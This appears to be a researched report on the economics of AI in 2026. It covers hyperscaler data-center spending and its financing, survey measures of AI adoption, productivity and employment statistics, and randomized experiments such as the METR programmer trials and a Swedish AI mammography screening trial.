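The five companies have already begun to raise more money from lenders and investors. FactSet calculated that their new debt equaled 9% of capex in their 2024 financial years and 32% in the 12 months to mid-2026. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt from July to September. Alphabet raised about $29 billion from debt and $12.4 billion from selling shares in the same quarter, after pricing an $84.75 billion share sale in June. The five companies also cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion in nine months. JPMorgan expects companies to raise $450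 billion for AI capex in 2027 by selling bonds with good credit ratings, up from $368 billion in 2026.

AI developers and smaller cloud companies can't borrow as cheaply as larger cloud companies, so chipmakers act as their guarantors. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations. Up to $105 billion of that supports a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years, according to *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Each guarantee takes effect only when a building is ready for use, and the first should take effect in Nvidia's 2029 financial year. Nvidia's exposure then shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia had not paid anything under its guarantees by November 2026.

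Nvidia could afford the loss, since the whole $118 billion is about as much as it sold in the quarter to October ($115.8 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*). But if OpenAI stopped paying rent, it would most likely be in a year when demand for AI was weak and Nvidia was selling fewer chips. Broadcom has the same problem with its guarantee of up to $43 billion on Anthropic's chips, and it had backed an earlier Anthropic deal for up to $29 billion, as Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reported. Moody's warned that Broadcom's risk would increase if it made several such deals within a short time.

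### What the spending has to earn

Even if companies borrow to build data centers, the data centers must eventually bring in enough money to cover their cost. To estimate the revenue needed, suppose the companies spend $720 billion in one year, 60% on servers that last five years and 40% on buildings that last 20. Suppose also that investors want a 10% annual return, and that 60 cents of each dollar of revenue remain after electricity, staff and other running costs, but before depreciation.

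- Servers: $432 billion over five years is $86.4 billion a year.
- Buildings: $288 billion over 20 years is $14.4 billion a year.
- Return: 10% of $720 billion is $72 billion a year.

That makes $172.8 billion a year. If 60 cents of each dollar of revenue goes toward that cost, the companies need about $288 billion of revenue a year. This estimate is a little high, because it charges the return on the full $720 billion every year even though the companies gradually recover their money. Treating the cost like a mortgage, with equal payments over the life of each asset, lowers the revenue needed to about $246 billion.

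The first three assumptions are close to figures from FactSet and the companies. FactSet expects servers and processors to make up about 60% of capex in 2026, up from about 43% in 2022, and the companies assume that this equipment lasts five or six years. Critics such as the investor Michael Burry think three or four years is more realistic. The table shows the revenue needed each year, in billions of dollars, for different server lives and margins.

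| Server life | 40% margin | 60% margin | 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 576 | 384 | 288 |
| 4 years | 486 | 324 | 243 |
| 5 years | 432 | 288 | 216 |
| 6 years | 396 | 264 | 198 |

Server life and margin matter more than the required return. Raising the required return from 10% to 12% adds only $24 billion, while cutting server life from five years to three adds $96 billion. Rental rates and second-hand prices for Nvidia chips released three to six years ago have held up well, which supports assuming a longer server life. FactSet points out that computing capacity is currently scarce, so old chips may lose value faster once the shortage ends.

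The hyperscalers don't report AI revenue separately, but their cloud sales give a rough idea of it. From July to September 2026, Amazon's AWS took in $46 billion, Microsoft's Azure about $33 billion and Google Cloud about $31 billion. They grew by 39%, 48% and 103% respectively, so their combined revenue was about $39 billion higher than a year earlier, or $157 billion on a full-year basis. By the same method as above, the four largest spenders need about $164 billion of revenue a year to justify their 2025 capex of $410 billion. The increase is close to that, which is encouraging for the companies, but the comparison isn't exact. The increase includes ordinary cloud services and one-off sales of Google's chips, and the capex includes Amazon's warehouses and Meta's data centers, which mostly serve Meta's own advertising business. To justify 2026's spending, annual revenue would have to rise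 by another $288 billion, nearly twice the past year's increase.

At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, just under a quarter of the $288 billion. But the owners of the machines receive only what Anthropic spends on computing. That was $9.9 billion in the quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), or about $40 billion a year. Much of this spending is already in the cloud companies' revenue, so adding the two would count it twice.

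Whether Anthropic makes money depends on which costs count. Tom's Hardware estimated that in the first half of 2026 it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run Claude for customers, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing are also deducted. Training and research used up most of the rest. In the third quarter the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out items such as a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, fell from 19% to 15%. Running an existing model is profitable, but a developer that stopped training new ones would soon lose customers to competitors, so training is hard to treat as a one-off expense.

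Growth could make these sums look very different within a year. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Four more quarters at that rate would bring it to more than $300 billion a year. But the growth rate is falling fast, from about 145% the quarter before. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, argues that revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI already shows people will pay for AI, which makes data centers about as risky as an ordinary investment in shares. That growth is evidence that customers will pay, but weaker evidence that they will pay enough, since much of the hyperscalers' order book depends on the same two developers.

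### Power, memory, credit and voters

Physical shortages may slow construction before investors lose patience. Late deliveries have already slowed it at Microsoft. According to Key4biz's account of Moody's report, connecting a data center to the electricity grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs. Developers of several American projects are therefore planning their own power plants. If a server becomes obsolete after five years and spends the first waiting for electricity, it has only four years to earn back its cost. In the example above, that delay raises the revenue needed from $288 billion to $324 billion.

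AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast memory that sits next to the processor. Only three companies make it. Customers have already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will produce in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mainly because it signed multi-year memory contracts. Gartner (2026), a research firm, expects memory chip sales of $837 billion in 2026, about half of all semiconductor revenue, and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

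A memory shortage limits how many servers companies can install, but it also raises the price of each one, which is partly why TrendForce raised its spending forecast.

Credit will probably tighten first for weaker companies. Oracle's capex was 174% of its operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year, according to The Next Web (2026), and in July S&P cut its credit rating to one step above junk. The other four hyperscalers still have total debt of no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The Standard's *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says* reported that many private credit loans come due between 2027 and 2029, when weaker borrowers may have to replace them at higher interest rates. Oracle and CoreWeave build capacity for AI developers, so their difficulties could affect the developers' plans even if Microsoft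 and Alphabet can still borrow freely.

Opposition from residents is harder to measure. Key4biz interpreted the results of the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States as a demand for stricter regulation of data centers and more public say in new projects. People vote on many issues at once, so the results are weak evidence of what they think about data centers. Local officials can still delay a project by refusing permits. Moody's expects data center capacity to keep growing in 2027, but says shortages of chips and power will make construction in the United States slower and more expensive than planned.

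### Falling share prices

Investors became more critical in October 2026. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after it reported its results, their largest one-day fall since it went public. Meta's fell 7%, although its revenue and adjusted earnings beat analysts' estimates. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in market value that month.

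The falls matter because companies now pay for part of the construction by selling shares. After a fall of 12.6%, a company has to sell about 14% more shares to raise the same amount, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, noted that Meta was creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Meta also had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, so it had no urgent need for money. Companies without such reserves depend more on investors' mood. The hyperscalers have signed commitments that prevent them from stopping construction quickly, but they could order less for 2028 and later, which would leave developers with less compute for new models.

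S&P Global says an investment boom usually goes through four phases, which it calls build, stretch, overshoot and digest. The boom turns when the expected return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Higher interest rates and lower share prices raise that cost, while disappointing revenue lowers the return. In 2026 financing costs rose for several of the companies, but revenue kept growing quickly.

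### Railways and telephone networks

John Turner, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, calls overspending that hurts investors but benefits society a "useful bubble", and gives 19th-century railways and the dot-com boom as examples. In Britain in the 1840s, investors rushed to buy shares in new railway companies. The shares lost more than half their value within about five years, but trains still run on many of the lines. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest, filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Other companies took over the cables, which later internet services used.

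By some measures the AI boom is no larger than those earlier ones. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment in the United States at 1.8% of GDP in 2026 and 2.8% in 2028, compared with peaks of 2–5% in earlier build-outs of general-purpose technology. S&P Global finds that large American companies are investing more heavily relative to depreciation than at the dot-com peak. But they started with far more cash. In 2021, S&P 500 companies held 3.3 times their annual capex in cash, about three times the ratio at the dot-com peak. S&P Global concludes that the financing is not yet as fragile as it was then, and considers the shift from cash to debt the main risk.

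Much of what an AI crash left behind would also lose its value sooner than railway lines or fiber-optic cables, which last for decades. People who bought those cheaply from bankrupt companies could still use them for most of their working life. In the $720 billion example, the servers are worth nothing after five years, and the buildings are worth $216 billion. If demand for AI arrived ten years later than expected, the buildings and their power connections would still be useful, but somebody would have to replace the servers at least once.

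## Use of AI across industries, and what national statistics show

The hyperscalers can recover their spending only if businesses in ordinary industries pay for AI year after year. About a quarter of American businesses used AI in the autumn of 2026, according to the official survey. Estimates from other surveys since 2025 range from a tenth of companies to more than two thirds, mostly because the questions and respondents differ.

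### Official surveys of companies

Every two weeks the U.S. Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses, a sixth of a sample that represents every American business with employees except farms. Each business in the sample therefore gets the questionnaire once every 12 weeks. The programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traced how the wording of the AI question has changed. Since November 2025 the Bureau has asked whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks.

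The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the results by the consultant Kent Applied. The Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with a presidential order, and added the old name in brackets. The rate was 24.2% in the next survey and 25.0% in the one after, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

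*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of businesses reply to the survey. If businesses that use AI are more willing to fill in an online form, the national rate is too high. Local figures also vary widely because the samples are small. *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors*, from the property news site CRE Daily, reported that use had risen by 14.9 percentage points in Tampa and fallen by 17.5 in New Mexico. Businesses are unlikely to have abandoned AI on that scale, so most of the swing probably comes from differences in who replied.

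Each year, national statistics offices in the European Union survey companies with at least ten employees. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, 20% of them used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021 (The Brussels Times, *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*). Rates ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Some offices have since published 2026 results. The rate rose from 26% to 37% in Germany (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026) and by 17 points to 55% in Finland (Tilastokeskus, *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026*, 2026). Statistics Canada asks a narrower question, whether a business used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the last 12 months.

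The next table shows the share of businesses using AI in each industry. The American rates come from different months of 2026. The retail rate is from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers the months to May. The health care rate is from early October, and the others are from CRE Daily's summer figures.

| Industry | United States | Canada (production only) | Finland |
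|---|---|---|---|
| Information (publishing, software, telecoms) | 43.7% | 42.3% | 96% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 37.6% | 32.4% | 79% |
| Finance and insurance | 36.0% | 40.4% | – |
| Health care and social assistance | 27.6% | – | – |
| Retail trade | About 14% | – | – |
| Wholesale trade | – | 7.9% | 71% |
| Construction | – | 9.2% | 32% |

Industries rank in much the same order everywhere, with office work ahead of physical work, but the share of firms that report using AI varies widely between countries. A Finnish wholesaler is about nine times as likely as a Canadian one to report using AI. Finland may really be ahead, but the two surveys also differ. A wholesaler that uses AI to write advertisements and sort invoices counts as a user in Finland but probably not in Canada, and the Finnish sample leaves out the smallest firms.

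Company size matters too, as the American averages for July 13 to October 4, 2026, and the German figures for 2026 make clear.

| Employees | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% | Not surveyed |
| 5–9 | 21.1% | Not surveyed |
| 10–19 | 22.1% | 33% (10–49 employees) |
| 20–49 | 23.8% | 33% (10–49 employees) |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 49% (50–249 employees) |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 49% (50–249 employees) |
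| 250 or more | 40.7% | 73% |

German companies report more AI use than American companies of the same size, so the exclusion of small firms can't explain the whole gap. Differences in the questions may explain some of it. The European questionnaire lists technologies such as speech recognition and image generation, and a manager who doesn't think of a transcription tool as AI may recognize it on the list.

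### Why the figures disagree

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". On that wording, the rate of AI use was 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization. Two months later it was 17.3%, mostly because the question had been broadened.

The old wording also misled investors. The rate of AI use among companies with at least 250 employees fell from about 14% to 12% in the summer of 2025, and Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* described demand for AI as surprisingly flimsy. Under the new wording, the rate for companies of that size rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

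The measured rate of AI use similarly depends on whether each company counts once or in proportion to its staff. Imagine nine shops with ten workers each and a bank with 910. If only the bank uses AI, 10% of companies use it, but 91% of workers work for a company that does. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of American companies used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. At very large companies in information, finance and professional services, the unweighted rate was 50–60%.

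Workers report more AI use than their employers do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of companies that used AI with a survey in which about 41% of workers said they used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for their jobs. TechInformed reported that 33% of companies and 62% of workers used AI in professional services, and 30% of companies and 63% of workers did in finance.

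Many employees start using a chatbot without asking. In the Census data, 23% of companies had workers who used AI for work tasks, more than the 18% that used it in a business function. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reported a U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation and Ipsos poll in which 19% of workers said employees experimenting on their own had driven adoption, and 11% credited guidance from the organization. The person who fills in the Census Bureau's form may not know about all of the AI use at their company.

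Surveys of executives give the highest figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% said their companies actively used AI. Polls by interested parties also tend to give high figures. *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), from Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, put use at 57% of German companies, 20 percentage points above the official rate for the same year.

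### Hours of use

A worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, so the share of work that involves AI is more useful for judging economic effects. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming measure this share in the Real-Time Population Survey, which reaches about 5,000 American adults online each quarter. AI assisted 5.7% of work at the end of 2025, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If 41% of workers were users, the average user had help with about 14% of their work, or five and a half hours of a 40-hour week. Executives surveyed by Yotzov reported only 1.5 hours a week.

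The Real-Time Population Survey also includes workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), a data page from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the total as a share of all hours worked by American employees, including those who never use AI. The share was 1.62% in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.16% a year later. At the end of 2025 it was 2.0%, which works out to roughly 20 minutes saved per hour of AI-assisted work. Experiments that time people directly are better evidence, because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI.

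### What people use it for

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe American adoption as "widespread but shallow". They showed each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation, and asked which ones they did and which they did with AI. In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers used AI, but the share passed 70% in only one occupation out of six. It did not pass 70% for any task. Data analysis and writing had some of the highest rates of AI use, and manual work and personal care some of the lowest. AI use often differs more between two people with the same job than between two occupations, and people who already use AI for one task tend to start using it for others. That suggests use will deepen as workers gain experience, even if few new companies adopt it.

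Use within companies is also limited. In the Census data, 57% of companies that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production and distribution were among the least common. Using AI to write advertisements can raise a manufacturer's sales without speeding up production.

AI companies can also study how people use AI by analyzing their customers' conversations. Anthropic publishes its analysis of conversations with Claude as the Anthropic Economic Index, and researchers have sorted conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in similar ways. Most of the use in these records falls into a few general activities, such as designing computer systems, editing documents and looking for information. Bick and colleagues found that the ten most common tasks account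 for 46–61% of use in the chat records, compared with 22% in their survey.

They think much of the difference comes from how the chats are sorted. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations went into the category "edit written materials or documents", though only 2.4% of workers have occupations that list this task. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tighten a contract is drafting a legal document, but the software that sorts the conversations has only the text, so it files the chat under editing. The three companies' records also differ from each other, with a correlation below 0.4 between any two, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

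Each AI company's usage records cover only its own customers. If programmers prefer Claude, its records will overstate how much of AI use is programming. The records also leave out people who don't use AI, so they can help show what accountants ask a chatbot but not how many accountants use one. A survey of workers is better for counting users, though it depends on their memory and honesty.

Surveys suggest that people have so far used AI mostly for assistance rather than automation. In the Census data, 66% of companies using AI used it only to help with tasks, and most of those that had replaced human tasks had replaced a small number. Among small-business workers who used AI, 64% mainly used it for their own productivity, such as drafting and summarizing, and 6% used it to automate work with minimal human involvement. The surveys could slightly understate automation, because people may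 not like to describe their own job as something a machine can do.

### AI investment in GDP

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate. AI contributes to growth when companies build data centers and when other companies become more productive by using them. Construction comes first, and it would raise GDP even if nobody used the data centers.

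GDP is the sum of spending by households, businesses and government, plus exports, minus imports. If an American company buys a $30,000 server made abroad, business investment and imports both rise by $30,000, so GDP does not change. The only data center spending that raises GDP is the domestic part, such as the building work, American electrical equipment and whatever part of the server's price goes to American producers.

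The four largest spenders plan to raise their capex by about $320 billion in 2026. Suppose three quarters of the increase, $240 billion, goes to the United States, and companies spend 60% of that on servers and 40% on buildings and power equipment made domestically. In an economy of about $32 trillion, the $240 billion equals roughly 0.7% of GDP before subtracting imports.

| Share of server spending that is imported | Increase left after imports | Contribution to growth |
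|---|---|---|
| 50% | $168 billion | 0.5 points |
| 80% | $125 billion | 0.4 points |
| 100% | $96 billion | 0.3 points |

The calculation leaves out other builders, such as Oracle, whose spending would raise the total. It also includes capex unrelated to AI and, unlike official growth figures, does not adjust for higher server prices. But it is hard to get a figure above about one percentage point on any reasonable assumptions. Growth over one quarter and growth in spending over a year are not strictly comparable, but most of the 4.3% must have come from something else.

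The GDP growth cited as proof that AI works therefore comes mostly from the construction boom. The hyperscalers are building because they expect AI to be profitable, so that part of GDP growth reflects their forecasts rather than their customers' gains.

### Output per hour

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years, although the share of businesses using AI had risen by about two fifths since November 2025. If AI were making workers much more productive, the growth rate should have risen.

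AI could still have had a smaller effect. Workers' time savings grew by 0.54 percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026. If workers had spent all the saved time producing more, AI would have added about half a point to productivity growth, or roughly a quarter of the year's 2.1%. (The total saving of 2.16% almost matches the year's productivity growth, but it has built up since the first workers began using these tools.) Productivity growth often moves by half a point for other reasons, so nobody could identify a contribution of that size from the national total.

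The effect may also be smaller than the time saved, because workers don't spend all of that time on more work. Among small-business workers, 28% said they used saved time to avoid overtime or extra hours, and 23% said they used it for breaks or personal tasks. When a worker goes home earlier, measured output per hour rises only if recorded hours fall.

There may be other gains that the figures miss. Some workers use the time AI saves them to do better work, and statisticians have trouble measuring the quality of a legal opinion or a consultant's report. Reorganizing a company around AI also takes staff time before it brings in any revenue. If three people in an office of 100 spend a year redesigning its procedures, and AI saves everyone else 2% of their time, the office will appear slightly less productive that year. The most capable tools are also new. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*,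 a running review of the research, Imas thinks it is too early for AI agents such as Claude Code to appear in the numbers.

The simplest explanation is that companies have not gained much from AI yet. In Yotzov's survey, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their companies over the previous three years, although they expected an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. Executives have no obvious reason to hide a gain, and many would like to announce one. However, they answered no later than early 2026, and AI use has risen since.

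Studies that compare countries or companies are more favorable to AI. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni (2026) found that labor productivity in European countries was higher where more companies used AI, especially for image recognition and automating processes. The study controls for differences between countries that stay the same over time, but a country that invests more in new equipment may gain both AI users and productivity as a result. Bonney and colleagues found that companies using AI more broadly perform better, but successful companies can more easily afford to experiment, so their success may partly explain their AI use.

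### Jobs

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, low by historical standards. Todd expected AI to advance quickly and found that most forecasters had underestimated it, but agrees that it has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

Few employers report cutting jobs because of AI. In the Census survey, about 2% of companies said AI had reduced their headcount. The Australian Bureau of Statistics asked businesses in August 2026 how AI had affected their job vacancies. Information Age's *AI is reducing job vacancies in these Australian industries* (2026) reported that 3.8% had fewer vacancies because of AI, 0.6% had more and about 82% saw no effect. In information media and telecommunications, 16% had fewer. These are percentages of businesses rather than jobs, so changes at a few large employers could affect a larger share of jobs.

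Employment has weakened among young American workers in occupations where people use AI to substitute for human tasks, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. It has held steady or grown where AI complements the work. Some companies that use AI heavily have hired more entry-level staff, but these companies were already larger and growing faster. Such changes could easily be missed in total employment figures, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce.

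To test whether AI is affecting employment, economists compare occupations by their "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work AI could do. Bick and colleagues found that the usual exposure scores explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in actual use between occupations. Clerical workers score high but use AI less than predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. If clerical jobs disappear, a comparison based on exposure would count the loss as evidence of AI's effect even in offices where nobody uses it. Some recent employment studies estimate exposure from chat records instead, but Bick and colleagues think these estimates are probably inaccurate too. They have published adoption rates by occupation and task that researchers could use in place of exposure estimates.

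## Experiments: how much AI raises output at work

Companies that adopt AI first were often already growing, which makes it hard to tell what effect AI had on them. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of the code-writing assistant GitHub Copilot, found that early adopters were hiring more workers each month before Copilot came out. Workers who choose to use AI may also differ from their colleagues, for example by having more tasks that suit it.

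Researchers can get around this problem by randomly choosing who uses AI, or on which tasks. With enough people or tasks, the two groups start out similar, so AI is the most likely cause of any large difference between them. Researchers can rarely do this with whole companies, because few chief executives would let chance decide whether their company uses AI. Most experiments therefore measure AI's effect on workers or tasks, but the hyperscalers' investors need to know its effect on the companies that pay for it.

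### Programmers who thought they were faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 programmers on their own work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. The programmers had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

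Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The table applies the forecasts and this result to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Source | Change in time with AI | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | −20% | 48 minutes |
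| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and checking the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. AI slowed them down most on the tasks they knew best, and several said it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects.

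The sample of 16 programmers was small, and the researchers warned against applying the result to beginners or new projects. The programmers also misjudged how AI affected their speed, which casts doubt on the time savings that workers report in national surveys and on the large gains that Anthropic's employees reported in an internal study. Other workers may not misjudge AI's effect as badly, however.

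### The 2026 follow-up

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time for a task by 18% among the original programmers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. AI had slowed programmers by 19% in the first trial, so the change is large, but six of the original 16 did not take part again.

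The trial had become hard to run because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to join. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from joining.

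This kind of selection can hide most of the gain from AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 10% on five of them and by 80% on the other five. The average saving is 45%. If the programmer withholds the five tasks that AI helps with most from the trial, it measures a saving of 10%.

Measuring time also became harder because programmers would give a task to an AI agent, which works through many steps without supervision, and do something else until it finished. It was unclear how much of the agent's running time to count as time spent on the task. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured, but calls its data very weak evidence of how large.

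METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that give everyone the same task. Using the same task prevents programmers from holding work back, but it can overstate how much AI helps. In a 2023 experiment, programmers finished a simple web server 56% faster with Copilot. Becker and colleagues point out that the task was unlike most programming and probably resembled code the AI had seen in training.

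### Customer service, office work and apprentices

Early experiments in other jobs generally found that AI helped beginners most. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarizes several of them. In one, customer-support staff became 14–15% more productive on average, and novices 34% more. In another, from 2023, people finished professional writing tasks much faster, especially the less skilled. Beginners also benefited most in a trial of 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the programmers gained 26% on average, but senior programmers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

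Four experiments tested other groups. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service staff at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, who could use, edit or ignore an AI's suggested replies. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tested German apprentices on some tasks that their training had not covered. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) tested employees of an industrial company, and *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani, 2026) tested adults online on a business problem.

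| Experiment | Participants | Average effect of AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Alibaba customer-service staff | Faster chats and better ratings, but just as many customers came back with the same problem | Staff with the lowest ratings |
| Brosch and colleagues | 673 final-year IT apprentices | Productivity 26–31 percentage points higher on tasks beyond their training | Apprentices who knew more about AI |
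| Klier | 128 office workers | Faster on all three tasks, with better quality on two and worse on one | Weaker performers, on the two tasks where quality rose |
| Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 adults aged 25–45 | Better performance | People with less education |

The best-rated staff at Alibaba did worse with AI, though average speed and ratings across all staff didn't show it. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back within three days. Over-reliance probably doesn't explain the decline, because they used and trusted the AI less than their colleagues did. Staff handle several chats at once, and when top performers used the tool, they spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly.

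An employer's gain therefore depends on whom it employs. A call center with many new staff could gain a lot, while a company full of specialists might gain little until the tools improve. The METR programmers knew their projects extremely well, which puts them close to the least favorable case.

Workers may also lose the gains from AI when they stop using it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants access to ChatGPT and training for data-science tasks outside their expertise. These consultants scored higher than a control group but lower than professional data scientists. Afterward, without ChatGPT, they answered technical questions no better than the control group. Such dependence would benefit companies that sell AI subscriptions, and one of the researchers works for OpenAI.

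Most of these trials are short. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a second experiment at Alibaba, which lasted 17 days. It included 647 employees, some of whom supervised an AI agent that answered customers itself. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the next day, so there was no comparison group over a longer period.

### A five-year trial of breast cancer screening

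Hospitals need evidence that a new tool is safe as well as fast, which takes longer to gather than evidence of speed alone. In European breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this method or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. The table combines their results with case counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

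| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the two years after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut the number of readings by 44%. The researchers mainly wanted to check that this did not cause radiologists to miss more cancers. They decided in advance that the rate of cancers appearing after a clear screening could be at most 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method therefore met this limit, but the 12% reduction could be due to chance.

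Doctors found 65 more cancers in the AI group, although the two groups were almost the same size. AI may have caught tumors that would otherwise have appeared years later, or tumors that would never have caused harm. If it caught tumors early, doctors should find fewer cancers in the same women at later screenings, which is one reason to keep following them.

The trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its full results came out in January 2026. The software has changed since. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, compared the version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older version. The newer version is probably better, but no trial of this size has tested it.

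Several questions remain before general use. The Swedish trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists, and its cost analysis was unfinished when the results came out, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. The results may also not carry over to other sites without adjustment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's system at 12 British sites, the images differed enough from earlier ones that the software's cutoff for flagging a case needed adjusting.

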